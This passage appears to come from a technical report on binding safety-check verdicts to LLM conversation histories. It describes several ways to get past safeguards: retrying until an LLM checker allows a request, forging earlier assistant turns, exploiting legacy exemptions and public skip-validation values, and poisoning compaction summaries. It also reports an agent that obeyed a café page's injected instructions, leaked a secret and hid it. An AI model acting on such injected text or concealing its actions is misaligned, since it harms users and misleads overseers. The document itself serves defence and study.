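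Repeated attempts also give an attacker more chances. If a checker that is itself a language model wrongly allows a request 5 percent of the time, and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one "allow" in 20 attempts is

1 − 0.95^20 = 64 percent

Wu and colleagues call this retry amplification. The service can reduce it by storing each refusal and returning it whenever the same context recurs. Small changes to the wording produce a different c, so the service also needs to limit attempts per account. Regenerating an answer similarly gives the model another chance to make a mistake, so each new answer needs its own output check, even if the input verdict is still valid.

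The customer should be able to start a new branch by returning to turn 2 and asking something else, but the manager's refusal must still apply. Otherwise, the customer could erase the refusal with a permitted action. The shop can prevent this by storing the refusal with the coat order, so that it applies in every branch.

Zheng and colleagues propose a "replay-or-fork" rule for tool calls made after a restore. If the new call means the same as an earlier one, the system returns the earlier result. If it differs, the system blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch. They suggest using a language model to compare the calls, but they haven't built this, and the model could make mistakes. Xu and colleagues used separate comparison rules for each tool. This cut the share of equivalent calls that went undetected from 13.9 to 0.9 percent, and the rules wrongly matched none of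 the 324 pairs with different effects.

### When a cached verdict is safe to reuse

A service can save a verdict to avoid rerunning the checker on an identical context. It may reuse the saved result if c, the policy version and the checker version are unchanged, the result hasn't expired, and the checker used no information outside the context. This saves work on retries and regenerated answers, but not on new turns, which change c.

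Some verdicts depend on things that can change while the conversation stays the same. If the checker looked up the customer's fraud history or today's exchange rate, the server has to include the value in c or look it up again. Vague references can also change meaning. Wu and colleagues found 1,357 expressions in saved agent states, such as "now" and "current state", that depended on something outside the saved state for their meaning. An approval for "the current order" could apply to a different order tomorrow, so the record should contain the order number.

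Two customers can share a cached result if the checker judged only the text and both have identical contexts. The server must still issue a separate record for each account. Sharing creates a small privacy risk, because an unusually fast reply could reveal that someone else has already sent the same text. A separate cache for each account avoids this.

Raising the policy version cancels all old verdicts at once, so the service should expect a burst of new checks. Until the new version reaches every machine, an attacker may find one that still accepts the old version, so the service shouldn't treat an urgent change as complete before then.

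To withdraw a single approval, the server marks it as revoked in the same database that records its use. In Xu and colleagues' design, revoking an approval stops a refund that hasn't begun but doesn't undo one that has. Restoring an old copy of the database could bring a revoked approval back. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, warns about this and notes that only 27 of the 435 works it covers offer any way to roll back an agent's state.

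### The complete record and the order of checks

The full verdict record combines the hash of the context with the fields that limit the verdict's reuse. In the example, the checker has approved the conversation on Tuesday under the new policy.

| Field | Example | What the server compares it with |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and key number | Chat verdict, key 12 | The intended use and the accepted keys |
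| Result | Allow | The result needed to continue |
| Context hash | 7c1e | The hash of what the model will receive |
| Policy and checker versions | 18 and 6 | The current versions |
| Account and conversation | A302 and 58f2 | The login and the current conversation |
| Turn number | 3 | One more than the last saved turn |
| Issue and expiry times | 10:00 and 10:05 | The server's clock |
| Single-use number | A random 128-bit value | The numbers already used |

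A tool approval also needs to include the tool, its exact arguments, the number of permitted uses and the identifier of the manager's decision. For the coat, the approval would permit one refund of 240 euros on one named order. It can expire later than the chat verdict, since a manager may take two days to decide.

The server verifies the record in this order:

1. It reads the purpose and key number and verifies the tag over the whole record.
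2. It checks the result, the expiry time and the policy and checker versions.
3. It compares the account with the login and the conversation identifier with the current conversation.
4. It turns the context into fixed bytes, recomputes c and compares the hashes. For a tool approval, it also compares the tool and arguments.
5. In one indivisible database operation, it confirms that the turn number is next, the single-use number is unused and nobody has revoked the approval. It then reserves the turn and marks the number as used.
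6. It passes the same fixed bytes to the model or runs the approved tool call with its idempotency key, and saves the result.

The server verifies the tag first because it can't trust any other field until it has done so. Rescorla gives a similar warning for early data. If a server records unverified parts of an opening message, an attacker can vary those parts so that copies don't look like duplicates. The server makes the simple comparisons before it computes the hash so it can reject an expired record without reading a long conversation.

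The database step comes last before the model or tool runs, so a request that fails an earlier check doesn't use up a valid approval. *PACE* (2026), a design for controlling agents' tool calls, also combines the freshness tests, the acceptance and the issuing of a token for the tool into one indivisible step, so two copies of a request can't both pass. The program that runs the tool then accepts each token only once, so nobody can replay it while the first call is still running.

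## Handling edited history without falling back to no check

People and programs change conversation histories for many honest reasons. Software replaces old turns with a summary when a conversation gets too long for the model. A customer asks the shop to remove a card number they pasted in, or corrects a message that had the wrong order number. The shop may also give its assistant a new tool or switch to a cheaper model partway through a conversation.

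All of these changes alter c, the hash of the context, so a server that accepts only exact matches rejects every one. The table shows how to handle each change without weakening the check.

| Change | Method |
|---|---|
| Summary of old turns | The server writes the summary and issues a new tag |
| Removal of a secret | The server replaces the secret with a placeholder and issues a new tag |
| New tool or rule | The shop's server appends a message that records the change |
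| Corrected message | The customer sends a correction, or the server starts a new branch from the last tagged turn before the mistake |
| Different model | The transcript stays the same, and the server requests a new verdict for the new model |

The safety check has to run again after any edit to the history, because the old verdict applies only to the old context. But a new check won't catch a forged earlier turn that the customer sends as a "correction", so the server has to make the edit itself or keep the turns it has already verified unchanged.

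### Appending a change

A model normally reads its tool definitions before the conversation, so editing one changes the beginning of the context. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* describes an alternative in which the developer leaves the original list unchanged and appends a system message that offers a tool, withdraws one or defines a new one. A new definition replaces any existing tool of the same name from that point on.

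The main purpose of appending changes is to keep the lower price for repeated text, but it also preserves evidence. Suppose the shop raises the refund tool's limit from 100 to 500 euros after turn 2. If it rewrites the definition, the limit appears to have been 500 euros from the start, and the assistant's request for a manager's approval looks like a mistake. If it appends the change instead, the history still shows the checker that the limit was 100 euros when the assistant asked. In a hash chain, the earlier hashes stay valid and the change becomes a new link.

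Only the shop's server should be able to append such a message. The model gives system messages priority over the customer's messages, so if the server accepted system messages from the browser, the customer could raise the limit. Anthropic also tells developers to keep tool output and retrieved documents out of system messages.

The checker has to work out which tools are available now, because the list at the start may be out of date. System messages that apply for only one turn cause a similar problem, because they stay in the stored history after the model stops receiving them. Hashing the stored history would therefore include a rule the model can't read, so the server should leave out expired messages when it computes c.

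Changing models can also remove a rule. Anthropic advises developers to keep sending the whole conversation when they switch, but some Claude models don't accept system messages in the middle of a conversation. Anthropic tells developers to leave the messages out for those models and restore them afterwards. If the shop had used such a message to add a rule that a person must review refunds above 200 euros, the rule would be missing while the other model was answering. The shop should put the rule in that model's system prompt or refuse to switch. It should take particular care when a router changes models automatically.

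### Summaries that the server writes and signs

According to *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a system compacts a conversation when

length of the history ≥ α × the model's limit

where α is a chosen fraction. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and α = 0.75, this happens at 150,000 tokens.

Many developers write the summary with their own software. Anthropic says this is probably the most common reason that programs need changes to work with its preserved thinking check. Since September 2026, its API has also offered signed summaries. AWS's *Compaction* documents the feature for Claude models on Amazon's platform:

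1. The client sends the conversation and asks for a summary.
2. The model writes the summary, and the server signs it.
3. In later requests, the client sends the signed summary in place of the old turns.
4. The server verifies the signature and returns an error if anyone has altered the summary.

The server keeps no copy between requests. If it can't sign the summary, it returns an error and requests a retry. The signature also covers tools that the developer added or removed during the summarised turns, so a client can't restore a removed tool by editing the summary.

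Anthropic's *Compaction overview* explains that developers can keep recent turns word for word after the summary. In the refund case, this lets the server summarise an earlier discussion of coat sizes without rewriting the assistant's statement about the manager. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes another option, clearing old tool results instead of summarising them. The shop would then need to exempt the result of the manager-approval lookup from clearing.

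OpenAI encrypts the summaries it returns, so neither the client nor a safety checker the client runs can read them. Anthropic's signed summaries contain readable text.

A signature on a summary proves that the server wrote it, but not that the original turns were genuine. If the customer alters turn 2 before the server summarises it, the summary may include a false claim that the shop approved the refund. The provider's signature then covers that claim, and the turn that could have exposed it is gone. Neither Anthropic nor AWS describes a check on plain-text assistant turns before the summary, so the shop has to verify the history before it requests a summary.

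The client can also influence a summary through custom instructions of up to 16,384 characters. AWS runs a classifier on these instructions and produces no summary if the classifier flags them. If the classifier is unavailable, the request fails. But an instruction to leave out administrative details could look harmless and still make the summary omit an approval requirement, so the shop's server should write the instructions instead of the client.

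Even an accurate summary can make a statement appear to come from a different source. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) examined seven recorded sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every automatic compaction put the summary where the user's request normally goes. A security program that took the latest record labelled as the user's got the user's own message at 96.2 percent of request starts, but got the summary after each compaction.

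The researchers then planted text containing a bank account in live sessions that used simulated banking tools, and the account survived automatic compaction in 19 of 20 sessions. A program that derives permissions from the user's request could then authorise a payment to an account the user never mentioned. The server should label a summary as a summary and record which claims came from tools. The safety checker should also read the new context in full, even if it has already allowed every original turn.

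When the server removes a secret, it also has to remove any later hidden reasoning that may repeat it. Keeping the old turn's hash as evidence can let someone recover the secret by guessing. If they know the first six digits of a 16-digit card number and can calculate the final check digit, the nine unknown digits leave a billion possibilities, which a modern graphics card can hash in seconds. Including a random value in each turn's hash, as in the Merkle tree, prevents this if the server deletes the value along with the secret.

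### Signed state transitions

A new tag shows that the server accepted the edited history, but not what the history was before or who changed it. *MutMem* (Saidi, 2026) proposes signing each change in a related system, an agent's long-term memory. Each memory has a weight between 0.1 and 3.0 that affects how often the agent retrieves it. The system adjusts this weight as it learns whether the memory was useful.

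If the system simply overwrote the weight, an auditor couldn't distinguish a legitimate adjustment from an intruder's edit. Saidi therefore computes a commitment for each change and signs it:

t = H(purpose label, company, memory ID, old weight, new weight, hash of the authorisation record)

s = Sign(private key, t)

The database accepts the change only if the signature is valid, the old weight matches the current one, and no other change has already been made from the same state. This prevents anyone from reusing a signature for another memory or creating two competing versions.

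In tests, the system rejected unsigned updates, signatures moved to other memories or companies, changes based on an outdated state, and forks. It also detected edits that Saidi made directly in the database. Over 20 changes, each took a median of 4.9 milliseconds and about 966 bytes of storage. Saidi didn't measure an unsigned version, so it's unclear how much of that time and storage is due to the signatures.

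The system also labels suspicious text without changing it. Saidi planted 500 false passages, and the system labelled all of them as probably poisoned, along with 4 of 18,808 clean memories. When the system ignored the labels, false passages appeared among the top five results for 94 of 100 questions, and the agent answered 40 percent correctly. Using the labels kept every false passage out of the top five and raised accuracy to 65 percent. Saidi had tuned the detector on the same material, so it might do worse on new attacks.

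Chat histories could use the same structure, with chain heads in place of weights:

transition = (conversation ID, old head, new head, type of edit, who authorised it, time)

The server would sign this record whenever it compacted a conversation or removed a secret, so that an auditor could follow the chain across the edit. The server would also need rules about which edits are allowed. For example, it might let customers remove their own card numbers but not let anyone rewrite an assistant's answer. Xing and colleagues define four kinds of update for VCT, but none of them covers compaction, so VCT would need a fifth.

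Saidi's system can't delete individual memories, only the whole store. That wouldn't suit a chat service. A shop, for example, has to be able to delete one card number. It could delete the text and keep the signed transition, but the auditor would then have to trust the server's description of what it removed.

As with tags, a change can have a valid signature and still be bad. Giovanny and colleagues point out that their integrity-check guarantees don't cover authorised writes.

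### How exceptions let forged history through

A strict check often comes with exceptions for older software, and an attacker can look for the conditions that trigger them.

The simplest exception is for conversations that have no tags because they began before the shop introduced them. If the server accepts untagged histories so these customers can continue, a forger can avoid the check by deleting the tag. Limiting the exception to conversations from before the launch doesn't help if the client supplies the start date. The shop should instead use its own records to tag old conversations. If it has no records, it should treat the old turns as unverified and stop accepting them after a fixed date.

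Older interfaces and models can have the same effect. AWS still documents an earlier compaction format alongside the signed one, and its example of that format contains no signature. Unless the server protects the text in some other way, a client could rewrite the summary. The two formats work with different models, so the choice of model can determine whether the summary has a signature, and the shop's server should make that choice rather than the browser.

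When a request uses an unsupported feature, returning an error is safer than ignoring the feature and carrying on, because the developer might otherwise believe that the protection was active. AWS returns an error when a developer requests a signed summary from a model that can't produce one, or leaves out the flag that selects the new format.

Exempting particular accounts from a check gives people a reason to obtain those accounts. On some models, for instance, someone with an older Anthropic account can still avoid the preserved thinking check. Anthropic dropped this exemption for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released ten weeks after the check began.

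An outage can also let prompts skip the check. Anthropic lets business customers have their own security server check each prompt before Claude answers. Customers can choose whether to allow or block prompts if that server fails. Allowing them keeps employees working, but then anyone who can overload the server can turn off the check. Blocking them is safer but makes Claude unavailable during the outage.

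### Google's exception for imported tool calls

Developers sometimes move a conversation to a new provider in the middle of a task. According to Google's *Thought signatures*, Gemini 3 models expect a signature with the first tool call in each step of the current turn and return an error if it is missing. Tool calls made by another company's model, or by a developer's program without a model, don't have this signature.

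For these cases, Google documents a fixed value that developers can put in the signature field to skip validation. It strongly discourages adding tool calls this way but allows it when a developer has no alternative. Without the exception, a developer might have to restart the task, and the new model could repeat actions the old one took.

The value is public and the same for everyone, so using it doesn't show that the developer had a legitimate reason to. Anyone who can edit the request can use the value with an invented tool call. The signature requirement therefore helps against accidental omissions, which can make Gemini's answers worse, but not against deliberate forgery.

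Removing the exception wouldn't protect the refund conversation either. Google doesn't validate tool calls from earlier turns or require signatures on ordinary text, so the customer could still alter turn 2. When the model makes several tool calls at once, only the first has a signature. Unless that signature also covers the others, a client could add a call to the group.

A provider could instead offer a separate import step. The developer would submit the old conversation once, and the server would tag every turn as "supplied by the developer". Later requests would have to include that tag and couldn't skip validation. The model could use the imported history, and the checker could apply stricter scrutiny to it than to turns the provider had generated.

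The new provider could go further if the old one had signed the conversation with a public-key signature. In a simulated handover between agents, Giovanny and colleagues detected all 20 cases of tampering at the receiving end, but only when the integrity check was sent with the data.

### What TLS downgrade attacks exploited

TLS has had similar problems with older versions and weak options. In October 2014, Möller, Duong and Kotowicz of Google published an attack called POODLE on SSL 3.0, an 18-year-old predecessor of TLS. Few websites still needed SSL 3.0, but most browsers supported it. Some faulty servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a newer version, so browsers retried failed handshakes with an older version.

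An attacker on the network could block the browser's attempts to connect with newer protocol versions until it fell back to SSL 3.0, which doesn't authenticate the filler bytes at the end of encrypted data. An attacker who could also make the browser send repeated requests could exploit this to recover a login cookie, using an average of 256 requests per byte, or about 4,100 for a 16-byte cookie.

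TLS already detected changes to the version number within a handshake. But each retry was a new handshake, with no record that the browser had just tried a newer version. A chat program has the same weakness if it sends a tagged history, receives an error and automatically retries without the tag. A relay could cause this fallback by faking the error.

In 2015, the IETF published RFC 7507, which adds a fallback signal to TLS. A browser that retries with an older version of TLS includes a special value in its list of encryption methods. If the server supports a newer version than the browser is offering, the fallback was unnecessary and the server ends the connection. An old server ignores the value and connects as usual. If an attacker removes the value, the two sides' transcripts differ and their Finished messages don't match.

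This works because the attacker doesn't control the browser. A chat client could send a similar signal to expose interference by a relay, as long as the client signed its request. But a customer forging the history could leave the signal out, so the server has to enforce its own rule, such as accepting only a new message when the request has no tag.

Logjam, which a team including Bhargavan published in May 2015, exploited a signature that covered too little. Some servers still supported deliberately weak encryption from the 1990s, when US export rules restricted stronger methods. The attack targeted Diffie-Hellman, a way for two computers to agree on a secret key:

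1. The browser asked for ordinary Diffie-Hellman, and the attacker changed the request to the weak export version.
2. The server sent weak 512-bit parameters and signed them.
3. The attacker changed the name of the chosen method in the server's reply back to the ordinary version.
4. The browser accepted the signature because it covered the parameters and both sides' random values, but not the name of the method.
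5. The attacker calculated the secret key and used it to forge the Finished messages.

After a week of computation for one set of parameters, the team needed about a minute to break an individual connection that used those parameters. The Finished messages should have revealed the changed names, but they depended on the key that the attacker had broken.

A chat service would make the same mistake if it tagged the text of an imported conversation but left the label "supplied by the developer" outside the tag. Someone could change the label to "generated by the model" and the tag would still be valid. The tag must therefore cover each turn's text and source, and the rules under which the server accepted the turn.

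In TLS 1.3, the server's signature covers the handshake messages before it, including the chosen method. The protocol also marks connections that fall back to an older version. If a server that supports TLS 1.3 answers with TLS 1.2, it puts a fixed value in the last eight bytes of its random number. A browser that supports TLS 1.3 ends the connection when it finds this marker. With Diffie-Hellman, an attacker can't remove the marker because the server signs the random number. The marker doesn't give this protection with an older form of key exchange in which the server doesn't sign that number.

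A model provider could similarly state in every signed reply the newest history format it supports. If a client that supports this format receives a reply in an older one, it can stop the conversation instead of falling back.

### Rejecting, removing or marking unverified history

Some histories will still fail verification. The server can reject them, which is the safest option for the refund because the model never receives the altered turn. But rejection also interrupts honest customers whose software has changed something harmless. If this happened in one in a thousand of the 10 million daily conversations in the earlier estimate, there would be 10,000 interruptions a day.

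Rejecting an edited history can also make a conversation unusable, because the client sends the same history with its next message and every later request fails too. If the server has a record of the last version it accepted, the error should identify that version so the client can return to it. If the server has stored the conversation, it can use its own copy instead of the client's.

Blanket refusals can severely disrupt harmless use. Giovanny and colleagues tested defences against instructions in the current message that told the model to accept a falsehood. A simple refusal rule limited acceptance to 2.4 percent but disrupted 33 to 100 percent of harmless turns. Rules that also considered the source of an instruction limited acceptance to 1.2 percent without disrupting any harmless turns. But when the researchers stated the falsehood as an accepted fact instead of an obvious command,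 the model with these better rules adopted it in 48 to 50 percent of turns, about the same as with no defence.

Removing the unverified turns keeps the conversation going, but the remaining messages may make no sense. Without turns 1 and 2, "Fine, please go ahead" doesn't identify a refund or an order. The assistant has to ask again, so the customer spends more time and the shop uses more model output.

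An attacker can also exploit a server that removes turns that fail the check. Suppose each turn has its own tag and turn 4 contains the manager's refusal. If the customer damages that turn's tag, the server removes the refusal for them. The server should instead discard everything from the first failed turn onward, tell the customer, and look up any refusal in its own records. Even then, the customer may have erased inconvenient turns.

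The third response is to pass the history to the model as untrusted text. The server puts the old conversation inside a single quoted document and states that nobody has verified it. It must not send the turns with their original labels, because the model would treat a forged assistant turn as its own. Removing the assistant label can help considerably. In Kaya and colleagues' tests, some instructions that a strict system prompt blocked under the user label still worked under the assistant label.

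It doesn't make the text safe, though, because the same prompt often failed to stop instructions to misuse a tool, even when they were labeled as user text. A server that passes on unverified history should therefore switch off tools that move money or change records. The customer can still ask about sizes or delivery times, but the assistant can't issue a refund based on the old conversation.

An untrusted statement may later become trustworthy. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for agent memory, shows the statement to the user and, if the user confirms it, creates a new trusted copy. The original stays untrusted, because the design never changes the label on an existing item. Text that a user pastes in also starts as untrusted. For a refund, the shop would need the manager to confirm the statement, because the customer could confirm their own forgery.

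The choice depends on why verification failed and what the assistant might do next:

| Situation | Response | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|---|
| The server has its own copy of the conversation | Ignore the client's copy and use the stored one | Continue normally after a new safety check |
| A tag is present but doesn't match | Reject, and offer the last verified version | Nothing until the client sends a valid history |
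| A tag is missing from a history that should have one | Reject, or accept only the new message | Start a new conversation |
| The conversation is older than the tagging system or the retained keys | Mark the history as untrusted | Answer questions, with high-risk tools switched off |
| The history comes from another provider | Import it once and mark its source | Use it as background, but verify facts before acting |
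| An old tool result has no valid tag | Remove it and run the lookup again | Continue with the new result |
| The server can't reach its keys or the safety checker | Reject temporarily | Nothing until the check works again |
| The next step would pay money or delete data | Reject any unverified history | Act only after checking the shop's own records |

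## What an intact transcript does not prove

Suppose nobody tampers with the refund conversation. The customer writes that the coat arrived torn, and the checker and the model read exactly the same words. A matching hash proves that the context is unchanged, but not that the coat was torn or that the assistant should issue a refund.

Binding establishes only that a context is unchanged, not that its content is true or that answering it is safe. Truth and safety are also separate questions. A user may describe where a former partner lives and works, then ask how to follow them unnoticed. Even if nobody has altered the conversation and every statement in it is true, a helpful answer would be dangerous. A novelist's chat may be full of invented facts and still be harmless.

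### Eight kinds of defence under the same attacks

In November 2026, Giovanny and colleagues published a comparison of eight kinds of defence. It covers 3,249 sessions with Gemini-3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-5.4 Mini. Most sessions had 15 turns. The model answered four ordinary questions about a topic such as arithmetic. In the fifth turn the researchers introduced a falsehood, such as 1 + 1 = 1, and checked whether the model affirmed it in that turn or the ten that followed.

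The researchers sort attacks by where the falsehood enters. A storage attack rewrites the model's earlier answers. A content attack puts the falsehood in material that looks authoritative, such as a search result. An instruction attack orders the model to treat the falsehood as true. The table shows how often two of the models affirmed the falsehood with no defence in place.

| Attack | Gemini | GLM |
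|---|---|---|
| Storage: rewritten answer | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| Storage: corrupted reasoning | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| Content: fake search result | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| Content: fake expert source | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| Instruction: order to accept the falsehood | 94.0% | 84.2% |

A transcript hash can detect only the storage attacks, which were also the least effective. However, a forged refund approval would be harder for a model to reject than a false fact.

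Three of the defences protect stored history: a plain hash, signed changes like those in Saidi's memory system, and a hash ledger like the one Jin and colleagues built. Four are older defences against malicious instructions: putting markers around untrusted text, repeating the task after it, warning the model about it, and checking whether the model still follows a harmless test instruction. The eighth is a group of three rules for handling orders to accept a falsehood.

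Comparing hashes detected all 126 altered histories on Gemini and all 126 on GPT-5.4 Mini, and raised no false alarms in 600 harmless sessions. The researchers then ran the defences side by side on Gemini and GLM.

| Defence | Altered history detected | Instruction attack detected | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hash, signed changes or hash ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Markers around untrusted text | 10% | 100% | 45% |
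| Task repeated after the text | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Warning to the model | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Test instruction | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Refusal of anything that looks like an override | Not tested | 100% | 40–100% |
| Instructions kept apart from data | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
| Refusal based on the instruction's source | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

The four older defences raised so many false alarms because the tested versions looked for phrases such as "peer-reviewed" and "verified expert data", which also occur in ordinary conversations. Each defence's false-alarm rate was measured on only 20 sessions. With so few, a measured rate of 35 percent could reflect a true rate anywhere between 18 and 57 percent, so the ranking of the four is unreliable.

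These four filters also reported the attacks they detected but didn't block them, and the model still abandoned its original task in 88 to 97 percent of the instruction attacks.

The last two rules in the table performed best, but they stopped working when the researchers restated the order as accepted fact. Gemini then affirmed the falsehood in about half of the turns, with or without the rules. This follow-up had only 20 sessions per condition on one model, but with the same rules Gemini had never affirmed the falsehood under the original order. When the researchers tried a separate AI classifier on the original orders, it missed more than half of them and wrongly flagged 4.5 percent of harmless turns with instruction-like wording.

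The researchers spread a falsehood over several harmless-looking fragments, and no check detected it. Gemini affirmed the falsehood in 20 percent of turns after three fragments, 30 percent after six and 34 percent after ten. GLM affirmed it in 18 percent of turns after six. Another version, which planted forged reasoning, also went undetected, but neither model ever accepted it. The two versions were tested in 120 sessions in total.

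### What the coverage theorem covers

Giovanny and colleagues explain this pattern with a coverage theorem. It assigns each attack to the one part of the system that the attacker must be able to write to: the stored history, outside content or the current prompt. Each part has its own check. The storage check raises a flag when

H(history now) ≠ H(history saved after the last turn)

The transcript check flags every edited history and no unedited ones. The content check compares each outside document with a list of expected sources and flags missing or forged source records.

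The paper gives only an informal argument that no filter outside the model can catch every instruction to accept a falsehood without also blocking legitimate requests, such as a request to explore a hypothetical. A second theorem shows that an attack made of several fragments can pass every check because each fragment is acceptable by itself.

The guarantee for storage and content applies to attacks that work through a single change, and it rests on four assumptions:

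- The attacker can't change the saved hashes or the list of sources, and doesn't have the keys.
- The software that saves the hashes is honest.
- The change is unauthorised. If someone with permission stores a falsehood, the storage check accepts it.
- Forged content has a faulty source record. A hacked website still has its genuine address, so its pages pass.

Under these assumptions, the first theorem follows almost directly from its definitions, so the perfect detection score confirms only that the software works. The 600 sessions without a false alarm are weak evidence about deployed services, because in the test one system both saved and reread the history, whereas real relays and clients may reformat messages in between. The failure to flag fragments was also predictable, since the researchers built them to satisfy every check.

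The test provides its weakest evidence on whether the storage check protects the model. In the rewritten-answer attack, GLM affirmed the falsehood in 2.7 percent of turns with the check and 2.5 percent without it. The question in turn 5 also repeated the falsehood, which makes the effect of the altered history hard to isolate. In the published arithmetic script for the corrupted-reasoning attack, the answer inserted into the history is correct, and only the question contains the falsehood.

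All the falsehoods were about general knowledge, and none was a harmful request. The results therefore don't show how often an altered history would lead a model to give dangerous advice or pay a refund.

The researchers also tried ten poisoned passages from an existing benchmark. These misled the undefended model in seven cases and in none when all the checks were on. But the passages had no source records, which made them easy for the content check to detect.

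### Genuine content with hostile instructions

A poisoned web page can pass every integrity check because the hostile text really was on the page. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) staged an example in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*. A user gave an agent a confidential reference number, told it not to send the number to outside services, and later asked for a café's opening hours. The café's page included instructions to open a "verification" address containing the number and not to mention this step. The agent followed them and reported only the opening hours, even though its system prompt included an instruction to treat tool results as untrusted data.

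This was a single conversation with one open-weight model, so it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed. But an integrity check would have found nothing wrong, because the page came from the address the user had given and the transcript recorded it accurately. The refund assistant faces the same risk if it looks up a parcel and the delivery company's page contains a sentence about an approved refund.

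The safety check therefore has to judge the agent's next action as well as the text it has read. In the café case, a checker could have compared the second address with the user's request to keep the number private. Giovanny and colleagues cite a design that strictly separates instructions from data, which cut the success rate of one type of injected instruction from 96 percent to zero. That design might not help with the parcel page, because "the refund is approved" is a statement, not an instruction. The refund tool would still need to check the shop's own records.

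An accurate record does help after a leak. In the demonstration, the user found the number in a log of outgoing requests and reported the incident without revealing the number. A second agent inside the protected system then traced the leak to the café's page.

### Harm that builds up over many turns

Some requests are harmful only in combination. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* describes requests that each look like ordinary research but together suggest an attempted cyberattack. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied picture stories whose hateful meaning comes only from the sequence of images. It recommends that a provider keep the user's inputs in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new image. A monitor that did this caught most of the hateful stories and raised very few false alarms.

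A conversation may deserve a refusal even when each message by itself deserves an "allow", so the verdict has to cover the whole conversation. Binding stops the user from secretly rewriting the early turns that reveal the pattern. But an intact record of each conversation doesn't connect requests that a user can spread over several conversations or, as OpenAI notes, coordinate across accounts.

Rereading the whole conversation for every message takes a lot of computation, so some designs carry forward a short record of the risk instead. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tracks how far the conversation has drifted, what it has disclosed and whether the model's refusals have become weaker. *THRD* (2026) judges each reply after sending it and uses the result to adjust the risk score for the next turn. This avoids delaying the reply, but the judgment would come too late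 to stop a refund.

If the client carries the risk score, the server has to protect it against alteration and replay, just like a verdict record.

Checking partial replies adds further computation and delay while the model is writing. To limit this overhead, *AERIC* (2026) monitors the model's internal activity as it generates the reply.

Reading more of the conversation doesn't always make a detector more accurate. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested a detector that estimates how training on a text would change the model, then compares that change with a known unsafe pattern. The detector scored a randomly chosen attack above a harmless conversation 98 percent of the time when the harmless conversations were artificial, but only 76 percent of the time when they were real. A threshold that suited the artificial data flagged more than 90 percent of the real harmless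 conversations. With real conversations, the detector worked best when it was given a single turn.

Other detectors may do better, but even a low false-alarm rate matters at scale. Suppose 1 in 10,000 of a service's 10 million daily conversations is harmful, and a monitor catches 90 percent of these while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest:

harmful conversations caught: 1,000 × 0.9 = 900

false alarms: 9,999,000 × 0.01 = 99,990

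Fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be harmful, so refusing all of them would mostly deny help to honest users. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) gives its monitor milder options, such as asking about the user's purpose or steering the answer, with refusal as the strongest response.

Judging behaviour over time also reduces privacy, because someone has to keep the earlier messages. Anthropic's 30-day retention requirement, which Axios reported, imposes this loss of privacy on business customers. With OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, the company instead receives only the category and severity of an alert. Shiina and colleagues point out that it is still unclear how much such signals could reveal over many reviews.

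### When the operator is dishonest

A shop that regrets promising a refund could rewrite turn 2, recompute the hashes and sign the result with its own key. It could also sign an "allow" verdict without running the checker. A model provider could charge for an expensive model and answer with a cheaper one. Song (2026) objects in *FlashProve-Next* that a signed receipt comes from the party whose cheating the customer wants to detect.

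If the user signs too, as in the VCT system by Xing and colleagues, neither side can later rewrite the visible conversation, but the signatures don't show what the model read.

Independent parties called witnesses can protect a log in a similar way. A witness receives each new hash and signs it only if the new log extends the previous one. This makes it much harder for the operator to show the customer one history and an auditor another, or to return to an older version. But the witness can't tell whether an entry was false when the operator first wrote it.

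### What protected hardware adds

Hardware attestation can show which software handled a conversation. Some processors can run a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read or change. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and the customer compares this with the hash of a version that they or an auditor have reviewed. If that version always runs the checker before the model, the operator can't skip the check unnoticed.

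*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses such signatures to tie a monitor's verdict to one exact output. In simplified form:

output record = Sign(H(system prompt, input record, model record, output))

verdict record = Sign(H(monitor model, output record, verdict))

The second record proves which monitor judged which output. It doesn't prove that the monitor judged correctly.

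Shiina and colleagues built a system in which an agent can send user data outside the protected area only after a log has saved the exact content, the recipient and the reason. The agent and the log both run in protected hardware, but a provider could still run two genuine copies of the log software, record the disclosures in one and show the user the other. The system therefore ties the agent to one log, identified by its public key, and the user checks that the records come from that log. The log also signs the number of the user's latest record together with a fresh random value from the user, so the user can detect missing or outdated records.

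On 723 agent tasks, the logging raised the average time from 153.7 to 154.3 seconds, or 0.44 percent. The comparison system also ran in protected hardware, so this increase doesn't include any slowdown from the hardware protection. All 13,402 requests that reached the outside tools matched a log entry.

Users still have to trust the chip maker, the people who reviewed the software and whoever publishes the expected hashes. The design doesn't cover leaks through timing. It also assumes that the provider won't openly abuse the log, for example by recording data encrypted so that only the provider can read it.

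Commercial use is at an early stage. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*, reports that OpenAI began a pilot with a small group of business customers in November. The pilot uses attested hardware to hide customers' data from OpenAI, which is a different aim from proving that a safety check ran. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the remaining challenges. Each update changes the hash that customers should expect, so someone has to review the new version too.

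### Proofs and random audits

A cryptographic proof can remove the need to trust the chip maker. In Song's design, the provider publishes a commitment to its model, hidden prompts and settings, then proves that it has a computation consistent with both the commitment and the reply. Producing a proof took 450 seconds on a graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by commercial standards. Checking a proof took about 10 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

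The proof covers random samples of the work. With the default settings, it is designed to catch replies in which at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens break the rules. A provider could therefore change "needs approval" to "approved" in a reply and still pass. Lowering that threshold from half to 10 percent would make a proof about 6.6 times as expensive, and a one-word change could still go undetected. Song also excludes the truth of tool outputs from the guarantee.

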